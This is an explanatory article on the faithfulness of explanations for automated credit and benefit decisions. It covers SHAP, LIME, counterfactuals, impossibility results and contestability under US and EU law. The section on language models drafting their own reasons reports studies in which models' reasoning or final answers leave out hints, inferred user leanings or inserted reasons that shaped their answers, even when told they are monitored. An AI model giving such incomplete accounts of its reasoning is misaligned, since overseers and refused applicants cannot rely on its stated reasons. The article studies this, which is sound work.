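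This is persuasive for tests that compare a model's outputs. Shanklin and colleagues are less persuasive when they treat the disagreement as one of detail within a single shared idea of faithfulness, because their framework allows only such tests. They acknowledge that someone could instead define faithfulness by a model's internal computation. The case of the lender that stops early suggests that credit law sometimes defines it this way.

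### A bank's method for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues used as a case study a procedure for adverse action notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022). The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure. It starts with a reference, a profile that the bank would approve. Closely related inputs are grouped into factors, so that several measures of missed payments count as one. Shapley values then divide the difference in risk score between the reference and the applicant among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

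Their illustration uses simulated credit card customers and a bank that refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. One refused applicant has a probability of 29.4%. The reference case, with each input set to its 75th percentile, has a probability of 1.6%. The method attributes 59% of the difference between the two probabilities to the applicant's short credit history and 36% to credit inquiries.

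Shanklin and colleagues identified the faithfulness test that the procedure implicitly uses to rank possible notices, and asked which of its choices could be justified in this setting. They did not measure how well the procedure works on real applicants.

There are good grounds for using a reference close to the approval line. A notice has to explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it is supposed to help people see where they fell short. The official commentary on Regulation B also accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference but did not use one in their illustration. On the model's scale, which measures risk in log-odds, their applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the line for refusal. About 93% of the difference that the method divided up therefore lay in a range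 where the bank would have approved the applicant. But the commentary also accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so it permits a reference near the line without requiring one.

How to treat joint effects remains unresolved. In the example of the four risk factors, the bank's method splits the joint effect of 4 equally between short history and utilisation, giving each 2. A two-reason notice would therefore name missed payments (3) and inquiries (2.5). Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

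Splitting the effect does avoid counting the same 4 points twice. That is a good reason to split it if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of responsibility, but Regulation B does not define the term that way. Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend ranking factors by their individual effects instead, because that fails in cases like the two-flag rule.

A bank could avoid the two-flag problem by testing whole notices instead of single factors. With 30 factors there are 27,405 possible notices of four reasons, few enough for a computer to test. Comprehensiveness would then favour naming both flags, and in the four-factor example it would favour a notice that includes either utilisation or short history. But the bank would still need a reason to prefer comprehensiveness to sufficiency.

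### Baselines and impossible applicants

To remove an input from a credit file, a tester has to replace it with another value, and the choice of value can decide the result. Suppose the tester fills the gaps with the values of a typical applicant, who happens to have high debt. Removing both flags now leaves a file with high debt, which the lender still refuses. The comprehensiveness of "late payments and high debt" falls from 1 to 0, so a correct explanation fails the test. The sufficiency of "you rent" improves from 1 to a perfect 0, because the lender would refuse the typical applicant anyway. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the choice of replacement values, called the baseline, can also change the results of research that ranks explanation methods by adding or deleting inputs.

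Requiring a baseline that the lender would approve prevents this failure, but the explanation can still depend on which approved applicants form the baseline. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared refused applicants in a simulation with two sets of approved applicants, both just inside the approval line. One set was a random sample, and the other consisted of the people the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between the sets changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals, although the model and the refused applicants stayed the same. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

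In one case, chosen because the change was especially large, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random sample also used 53% of their limits on average, but only about half had missed payments, so missed payments were the leading reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so credit use became the leading reason. Both groups fit the description "at or slightly above the passing score". To get reproducible results, a regulator would have to specify which approved applicants to use for the comparison.

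Altered files can also describe people who could not exist. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so if a tester lowers this applicant's utilisation to 27% but leaves the balance at $16,229 and the limit at $30,809, the three figures cannot all be correct. The model was not trained on such files, and its output for them may be close to arbitrary. A test could then reject a good explanation, or accept a bad one, because of how the model behaves on a file that no applicant will submit. Research on text models has the same problem, since evaluators have typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values, according to *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021).

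Nair and colleagues recommend changing closely correlated inputs together, and Sudjianto and Burakov do this with balance, limit and utilisation. This keeps the three figures consistent with one another, although the new combination may still fit badly with the rest of the file. It also makes the result less specific, because the lender cannot tell from a high score for "revolving credit" whether the notice should mention a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. Retraining the model without the input would avoid the impossible files, but the tester would then be examining a different model from the one used to refuse the applicant.

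### What a legal rule would have to specify

Neither the European Court's "actually applied" nor the US requirement to "accurately describe" the factors specifies which files a tester should compare or what result to expect. A testable rule would first have to define what a list of reasons means. For a credit notice, it could mean that the lender would have approved the application if the listed factors had matched those of an approved applicant and the rest of the file had stayed the same. This is a form of comprehensiveness that uses the final decision as the output. The notice that gives only late payments would fail, and the one that gives both flags would pass. To exclude padding, the rule could also require that the application would still be denied if any one of the listed factors were left unchanged. A notice that also mentioned renting would then fail.

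Such a rule would sometimes conflict with existing advice. If an applicant falls 100 points short because ten factors each lower the score by 20 points, a notice would need five reasons to pass, one more than is helpful according to the commentary on Regulation B. Any five would do, so the rule would not determine which five the notice should list.

The rule would also have to specify which approved applicants serve as the reference for comparison, which inputs must change together, and how to exclude applicant files that could not exist. If lenders could make these choices after seeing the results, they could keep changing them until a convenient explanation passed. If the law requires explanations to describe the factors a lender actually considered, as Regulation B does, the tester would need records of the decision process as well as the model's outputs.

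A test of faithfulness also needs a pass mark. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find, because explanations lose information by simplifying. They want measures of when an explanation is faithful enough, either for a type of model and task or for individual cases. An average is poorly suited to a duty owed to each person, because if 95% of a lender's notices pass, one refused applicant in twenty still receives reasons that failed. The lender could instead test every notice before sending it and hold back those that fail. This only requires running its own model a few more times.

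Finally, a rule would have to require new tests whenever the model changes. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a model to classify human rights cases, with and without an adjustment meant to reduce stereotyping. The adjusted model classified cases just as well, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations was worse in all five training runs. A lender that monitored only its model's predictions would not notice this kind of change.

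## How far do explanations depart from what models compute?

Researchers look for indirect signs of how often explanations go wrong in practice. They compare several methods on the same decision, scramble the model to see whether its explanations change, or plant a cue and check whether the stated reasons mention it. Others have proved mathematically that people cannot answer certain questions from certain scores.

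### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 routinely used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

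The researchers then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each input. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on data about German loan applicants, which had 20 features instead of seven. It was milder in some settings, such as photographs, where about 95% of the image regions that LIME and SHAP picked as most important were the same. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

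Explanation methods still disagree about which features matter most. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 features. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features, but two random lists of ten would share about six on average. LIME's top feature, owning a home, came eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either being mistaken. But a notice has to give one set of principal reasons, so the lender needs a basis for choosing between the two methods' results. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare lenders the choice, but two methods can agree and still mislead. For the two-flag rule, LIME and SHAP both give the flags equal scores, and an applicant cannot learn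 from those scores that clearing only one flag would not change the decision.

Lenders can also get different reasons by training the same kind of model again on the same data. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the feature that SHAP ranked highest changed between training runs in 68% of 77 public datasets. This happens when inputs are closely correlated, as income and debt-to-income ratio usually are. Two equally good models can then rely on different inputs because of random choices during training. The paper proves that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across retrained models and place one input above the other in every correlated pair. Averaging over many models gives a stable ranking, but only by leaving such inputs tied.

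*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found a similar pattern in Taiwanese credit card data. Rankings were stable for the strongest and weakest predictors of default but varied for the rest. The study suggests that lenders should hesitate to treat a highly ranked but unstable variable as a consistent driver of decisions. That is sensible advice for studying what predicts default, but a notice must describe the model used to refuse the applicant. If that model relied on income, income is the faithful reason, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on debt. The arbitrariness comes from the model, and an accurate notice would reflect it.

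### Explanations that survive a scrambled model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A neural network stores everything it has learned in its weights, which are numbers set during training. In f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, w₁ and w₂ determine how strongly the output responds to each input. An explanation that reports the weights must change when they change. The researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and compared its saliency maps before and after.

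*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps of the important parts of an image did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such a map can look convincing if it traces the outlines in a photograph, but it would trace them for any model. A comparable tool in lending would give late payments as the reason for a refusal whether the lender used its real model or a random one.

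Two replies narrowed this finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that methods do respond to scrambling if they leave the gradients unmodified. Guided Backpropagation modifies them. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result also depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the check.

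Researchers still check whether explanations change when a model's weights are randomized. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied this check to a new image classifier, whose maps changed considerably. But a tool can pass the check even if all its explanations are wrong. If it always named the input with the smallest weight as the most important, its explanations would still change whenever the weights did.

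### Testing the tools that lenders buy

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab, an American nonprofit research organisation, to test commercial tools for adverse action notices. They built two simple credit card models and two complex ones with hundreds of features, using real credit bureau records. Five companies applied their own tools to these models, and the researchers added four open-source versions. Each tool had to name four features behind each refusal for 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%.

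No one knew the correct explanations, so the researchers devised two indirect tests. In the matching test, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features. If those features accounted for the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. In the improvement test, they changed the four features, for the better where possible, and ran the model again. The table gives average results for the complex models.

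| How the tool chose four features | Matched applicants the model would accept (lower is better) | Refused applicants accepted after the changes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP scores | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best SHAP tools did far better than chance. Changing the features they identified also lowered the predicted risk more than changing the features most closely correlated with those, so the tools could distinguish important features from closely correlated ones.

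Other tools used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their scores, ignoring whether the scores were positive or negative. With one of them, the model would have accepted 24% of the matches. A large negative score means a feature counted in the applicant's favour, so these tools could list an applicant's strengths as reasons for refusal. A vendor can therefore get wrong reasons from a good method by choosing one setting badly, and the notice would look the same.

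Despite its poor results on other models, LIME outperformed the SHAP tools on the simplest one, a logistic regression. Improving the features that LIME named got 16% of applicants accepted, compared with 9% for the best group of SHAP tools. LIME explains a decision as a weighted sum of features, which suits logistic regression because that model is itself close to a weighted sum.

The matching test is lenient because a feature can pass if it is merely correlated with the real reason. Among the lender's applicants in the first section, everyone with a flag rents, and the lender refuses all the other renters too, so "you rent" would pass perfectly. It would fail the improvement test, because changing "rents" to "owns" in the file doesn't change the decision. It is therefore important that the same SHAP tools led on both tests for the complex models.

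About 87% of applicants would still have been refused even after all four features changed. Blattner and Spiess point out that each feature has only a small effect in a model with hundreds of them, and that some applicants were far from the approval threshold. The four features could be the most important and still account for only part of the refusal.

When two of the better SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they agreed on only 1.8 of the four features on average. Some disagreements were trivial, such as one tool naming mortgage payments 30 days late and another naming payments 60 days late. Grouping features into broader categories raised the average agreement to about 2.3.

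Grouping features also changes their scores. Sudjianto and Burakov note that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants with all three of these features: payments 30 days late, payments 60 days late and high debt. Measured against an applicant with none of them, each feature scores one third, so the two late-payment features total two thirds. If the lender treats late payments as a single feature from the start, late payments and debt score one half each. A vendor that adds up ready-made SHAP scores could therefore rank the reasons differently from one that groups the features first.

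The companies also had to propose changes, ideally no more than four, that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, their proposals averaged eight changes and succeeded for 80% of applicants. For the two complex models, they averaged 62 and 137 changes and succeeded for 36% and 27%. One tool reached 98% on a complex model, but its proposals averaged 235 changes per person. For more than a third of applicants assessed by the complex models, the proposed changes included none of the four features that the same company had given as reasons for the refusal.

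FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that some techniques gave reliable information about complex models, though none was best for every regulatory task. This is a fair comparison of the tools, but it does not show that any of them would produce lawful notices, because the credit bureau had concealed some feature descriptions and the researchers could not test how companies turn features into stated reasons. The models tested were also less refined than those lenders use.

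A newer comparison adds little independent evidence. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate exact SHAP values at 5 out of 5 on two aspects of faithfulness and LIME at 2. ChatGPT produced the initial ratings, and the authors revised them based on published research, without running new tests of the methods.

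### Why a score may not show the effect of a change

A tool can identify important features without showing which way an applicant should change them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for a large class of methods, the scores alone can be no better than guessing at this. Their theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a baseline group. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy, and it is not completeness in the legal sense.
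- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input's score depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a common method for explaining neural networks. The theorem also assumes that the baseline group includes values some way from the applicant's own. Finally, it assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and quite differently elsewhere, as neural networks of ordinary size can.

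The proof uses the baseline. For example, two models could predict default risk only from the number of credit accounts a person has, and an applicant could have five accounts.

| | Risk with 4 accounts | Risk with 5 | Risk with 6 | Average risk for all applicants | SHAP score for 5 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28% | 30% | 32% | 20% | +10 points |
| Model B | 32% | 30% | 28% | 20% | +10 points |

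With a single input, the SHAP score is the applicant's risk minus the average, so it is the same for both models, but the applicant should close an account under model A and open one under model B. The averages can match because the models can differ for people with many more or many fewer accounts. One can produce any score by changing a model's predictions only for people whose number of accounts is far from the applicant's.

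Anyone who sees only the score must give the same advice in both cases, and that advice will be wrong in one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues express this as specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1. The two terms are the lowest chances, across all the models considered, of recognising a model in which risk rises and one in which it falls. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a higher total than a coin toss.

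This result concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more accurate on real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight datasets, including one on credit approvals, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect of changing one input by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably.

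Blattner and Spiess, by contrast, found SHAP better than LIME on complex models. The results most likely differ because the two studies tested different uses. SHAP compares an applicant with a baseline group, which helps to identify where the applicant stands out unfavourably. This is mostly what a list of principal reasons requires. Advice on reapplying requires predicting the effect of a small change from the applicant's current position, which SHAP was not designed to do.

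Lenders can still learn which way a change in an input would move a prediction. The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose SHAP scores do reveal this direction. Some lenders constrain a more complex model so that, for example, predicted risk can never rise with income, which tells them which way to advise an applicant without using SHAP. Any lender can also check one proposed change to an applicant's file with a single run of its model, although Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a thorough search for sensitivity to ten inputs could take about 20,000 runs.

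### When an irrelevant input outranks a relevant one

Marques-Silva and Huang found a different fault in Shapley values, which remains even when the values are calculated exactly. They count an input as relevant to a decision if it belongs to a set of inputs that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are, and that contains nothing superfluous. An input that belongs to no such set is irrelevant. Under the two-flag rule, late payments and high debt are each enough to fix the output, so both are relevant, while renting is irrelevant.

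An invented pricing rule shows how an explanation can go wrong. A lender charges everyone with an overdraft 1 percentage point of extra interest. People without an overdraft pay nothing extra if they own a home and 4 points extra if they rent. A customer who has an overdraft and owns a home therefore pays 1 point extra. Her overdraft alone determines that charge, because she would pay the same if she rented.

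Suppose the four combinations of overdraft and housing are equally common, so the average surcharge is 1.5 points. Adding her two characteristics in each order changes the expected surcharge as follows.

| Order | Change from the overdraft | Change from owning a home |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraft first | −0.5 (from 1.5 to 1) | 0 |
| Home first | +0.5 (from 0.5 to 1) | −1 (from 1.5 to 0.5) |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 |

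The overdraft, which settled her surcharge, scores zero. Owning a home, which made no difference to it, gets all the credit.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) describes this combination and three milder versions, such as an irrelevant input with a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can also outrank relevant ones in functions with a yes-or-no output and any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva, 2023) concludes that these results challenge the use of such scores in high-stakes settings.

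The SHAP scores are arguably right about what they measure, since learning that someone owns a home does lower the expected surcharge from 1.5 points to 0.5. *The Attribution Impossibility* makes a similar point about its own theorem, stressing that SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. But the customer wants to know why she is paying extra, and the scores would give her the wrong answer.

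A better defence is to change the baseline. The Wells Fargo procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examined compares an applicant with one approved profile instead of an average. If the reference here is a homeowner without an overdraft, who pays nothing extra, the overdraft scores 1 and the home scores 0, which is correct. But if the reference is a renter without an overdraft, the overdraft scores −1 and the home scores −2, so the irrelevant input again has the score of larger magnitude. A well-chosen reference fixes this case but not the general problem.

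These proofs also do not show how often such reversals happen in real credit models. SHAP did well in Blattner and Spiess's tests, which suggests that its scores are usually informative, but a lender that sends thousands of notices still needs to find the exceptions.

### Limits of every method and limits of some

Some critics argue that post-hoc methods are flawed as a whole. Leonelli maintains that these methods are inherently unstable, giving very different explanations for nearly identical files, because they replace a complex function with a simpler surrogate. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, claim that no post-hoc method can certify that a model reasons the same way about different groups of people.

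Popoola and Sheppard have a strong case against any method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, because such a method cannot distinguish the lender that stops checking once it finds late payments from the one that always checks debt too. This limit applies to LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, but not necessarily to methods that examine a model's internal calculations. Any explanation shorter than the model also leaves something out, so it will fit other models too.

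The other results are narrower. Leonelli's argument applies to surrogates, and even an unstable surrogate explanation may be correct, because some models do treat similar applicants differently. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues covers complete and linear scores, and the reversals that Marques-Silva and Huang found concern Shapley values. None of these results refutes a counterfactual that the lender has tested on its own model.

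### When a language model writes its own reasons

Language models can write reasons for their own answers, so a deployer may see no need for LIME or SHAP. Many models now produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before the final answer. The model generates this passage in the same way as any other text, and the passage may omit things that influenced the answer, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached it.

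To test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question with and without a hint. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint. *CRoS* (2026), which reports a training method that improves faithfulness, uses a careful version of this test. It takes questions that the model answers correctly and adds a hint pointing to a wrong answer, so a switch to that answer is probably due to the hint. Because the questions are open-ended, the model is unlikely to reach the suggested answer by chance.

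Earlier tests found low rates of acknowledging hints in two models from early 2025, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The figures are imprecise, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

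In Young's study, a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, but the answers may also omit it because they are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, this is Young's most important finding for legal notices, because a notice resembles the final answer. An applicant could receive a letter that omits an influence that appeared in the model's reasoning.

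In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including the large DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models for views on matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and included text that revealed the user's own leanings. The text was either a summary that stated the leanings or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in a document retrieved by a software tool.

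The study required a model's reasoning to state that the model was adapting its answer to the user's views, not just mention those views, which is a stricter standard than most earlier studies used. All 15 models met it less often when the information about the user's views came from a retrieved document than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the views than when the views were stated. The drop for retrieved documents ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

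The share of all answers that follow a cue without acknowledging its influence is the share that follow the cue times the fraction of those that don't acknowledge it. If half of all answers follow the cue and 40% of those acknowledge its influence, then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of all answers follow it without acknowledgement. A model that often follows cues can therefore give many such answers even if its acknowledgement rate is high.

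These experiments used exam questions and political opinions, so their percentages do not apply to loan or benefit applications, but the direction of the results is still a bad sign for such applications. An official seldom tells a model that a claimant is religious, but a bank statement in the file may show regular donations to a church. Gema and colleagues found that models were least likely to declare influences they had to infer from a document.

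### Notices drafted by the model

US credit law requires notices to describe the factors "actually considered", and European law requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". If a language model both makes a decision and drafts the notice, its text is weak evidence of either. Asking the model what it relied on only produces more such text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) demonstrates this by inserting invented reasons into models' reasoning, such as that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted him. The inserted reasons shaped the answers, but the models' explanations did not disclose them.

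Better instructions do not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the 15 models to attribute relevant information to its source, the gap between messages and documents narrowed for only seven. For Qwen 3.5, the gap narrowed mostly because undeclared influence from the user's message increased. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 percentage points.

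A deployer can test the drafted reasons. If the letter gives insufficient income as the reason for a refusal, staff can raise the income figure in the file and rerun the model, several times if its answers vary. They should also change details that the letter does not mention, such as the claimant's address or the donations on the bank statement. If removing the donations turns a refusal into an approval, the letter has omitted a factor that affected the decision. These reruns need the same care as tests of any other model, because when two grounds are each sufficient for refusal, changing only one will not change the decision. They also reveal only the influences that someone thinks to check.

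The deployer avoids much of this work if the language model has no part in the decision and only puts recorded reasons into plain language. Staff can then compare each letter with the record line by line. The letter will be as faithful as the record, provided the model has added nothing and left nothing out.

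## How much must an explanation contain before a person can contest a decision?

A faithful explanation can still omit information a person needs to contest a decision. Under the two-flag lending rule, the notice that mentions only the late payments is true, but the applicant could pay off the arrears, or prove that they belong to a namesake, and still be refused again because of her debt. If the debt was also the namesake's, she has to start a second dispute over the same mistake.

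How complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose, so laws with different purposes require different content. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived separate requirements for explanation methods from the GDPR, fiduciary duties, and product safety and liability law. A company director who must defend relying on a model needs different information from a borrower who was denied a loan based on its output.

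### The case for counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell hoped counterfactuals could help with all three purposes they distinguished, partly because a lender can find them with little computation and without explaining the model's internal workings, and applicants can understand them without knowing statistics. They also argued that people who learn which facts decided the outcome have something to contest, and that this would give them more protection than the GDPR envisaged.

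*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that this earlier work did not determine when such a challenge should succeed. That depends on what is wrong with the decision and on how much the person has to prove.

### Which grounds for challenge a counterfactual reveals

Alice Huang and Thomas Grote's *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information can meet a "triggering standard" by showing a serious possibility of error, or a stricter "overturn standard" by showing enough to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote require only the first, so a refused loan applicant does not have to prove the lender wrong to have the case reviewed.

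Advice on reapplying assumes that the decision was right and that both sides want the applicant to succeed. Someone who contests a decision suspects it was wrong, and the deployer may prefer not to reveal the error. People who reapply also need counterfactuals about things they can change, such as their savings, while showing discrimination often requires counterfactuals about things they cannot change, such as race or age.

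A job applicant who learns that the employer would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white candidate has strong grounds to challenge the decision. But one more year of experience might also have earned the applicant an interview. If the employer's program looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, it may report only the year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even if it isn't the smallest change.

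Finding that counterfactual can take many attempts. Perhaps neither being white nor being a man would have changed the result alone, but being both would have. Even if each characteristic that an employer may not consider has only one alternative value, n characteristics give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

The same counterfactual can also be enough for one person but not another. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview, but not that his illness had lowered his score or was irrelevant to the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs indicating that his illness had not affected his performance. An applicant without such reports would have a weaker case.

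Sometimes a model learns a sensible pattern that does not fit a particular person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. This counterfactual reveals the pattern, but only someone who knows about both iron and thalassaemia will see why it does not apply to him.

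Counterfactuals, which describe a change that would have altered the decision, are least efficient at finding wrong data. A mortgage applicant who learns what debt-to-income ratio she needed can calculate her real ratio and discover an error in the bank's records. But the program may report a change to some other factor, so it would be easier for the bank to show her its records and ask whether they are correct.

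Huang and Grote propose letting people choose several counterfactuals to test. Behm could then have asked about the personality test and about his race, instead of learning that a doctorate would have got him the job. But people may not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote also want case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help them. That would make contesting decisions more realistic, but it would give up much of the original appeal of counterfactuals, which were easy to produce and needed no expert.

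### Why common explanations cannot prove a refusal wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing a decision, and they answer by the deployer's own standards. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%. The paper distinguishes three decisions:

- The decision that fits the real outcome: approve if this applicant would in fact repay.
- The decision that fits the evidence: approve if p(x) > 0.5, where p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with the facts x.
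- The actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > 0.5, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file, which may be wrong.

An applicant has a ground for reversal if the actual decision differs from the one the true probability of repayment would support, or from the one that would be right given whether the applicant would repay. Nobody can observe that probability or know in advance whether the applicant would repay, so people use rules of thumb instead, such as that very similar applicants should get the same decision, or that asking for a bigger loan should not improve someone's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that little follows when an explanation conflicts with such a rule, even if the rule is correct.

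If a tiny change to a file would turn a refusal into an approval, although both versions of the file deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the counterfactual does not show which. In an example adapted from the paper's appendix, each applicant has a single characteristic x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The model estimates this probability as 2x if x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise.

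| x | True probability | Model's estimate | Right decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |

If a lender correctly refuses an applicant at 0.20 but would have wrongly approved 0.26, an applicant who learns this has found a real mistake, but not one in their own refusal.

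A LIME explanation can prove even less. At 0.60, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. Some of the model's estimates must therefore be wrong, yet the model makes the right decision for this applicant and for everyone nearby. Anchors, the paper's third method, looks for conditions under which similar files almost always get the same decision. If those conditions conflict with a correct rule of thumb, some nearby decision must be wrong, but again it may not be the applicant's.

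Freiesleben and colleagues also found a conflict in German credit data. Their model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. They had deliberately let this model overfit, and its predictions were correct for only 68% of test cases, whereas predicting good credit for everyone would have been correct for 70%. The example illustrates such a conflict but doesn't show how often lenders' models produce one.

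Counterfactuals remain useful despite these proofs. If a refused applicant would have been approved for a larger loan, that may not be enough to overturn the refusal, but it is a good reason to review the case. The paper also treats discrimination separately. If a lender would have approved an otherwise identical white applicant, the refused applicant has a ground for challenge even if the model's estimate was accurate.

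### Wrong data, missing facts and disagreeing models

An applicant can justify reversing a decision by showing that it was based on wrong data, without any explanation of how the model works. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a lender's model makes the right decision when it has the right data. On that assumption, if the applicant proves what her correct data are and the model reaches a different decision with them, the original decision was wrong. The lender could deny this only by questioning the model it relies on.

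Under the two-flag rule, correcting only the late payments would not justify a reversal. The applicant therefore needs to see the recorded data and find out what each correction would do. The paper proposes "what-if" access for testing corrections. People could choose a limited number of altered files and receive the model's output for each. The applicant would then not have to rely on the lender to mention the right entry.

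People may also have relevant facts that the model did not use. A student accused of cheating, for example, can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes with such evidence than without it. But real deployers do not have ideal predictors, and applicants will submit the facts that help them. The proof therefore supports requiring deployers to consider new evidence, but not requiring them to accept it. People also need a list of the model's inputs to tell which facts are missing.

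The paper's third kind of evidence is disagreement between similarly accurate models. A lender could train 100 such models and find that 30 would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse. At least 30 of the models are wrong about this applicant, whichever decision is right, so a lender that picked one at random would have at least a 30% chance of making the wrong decision.

A 70–30 split among the models doesn't mean this particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because all 70 refusals may be right. Agreement doesn't prove much either, since 100 models can share the same mistake. A split like this is a strong reason for a person to review the case, but a corrected file that changes the result is stronger evidence of an error.

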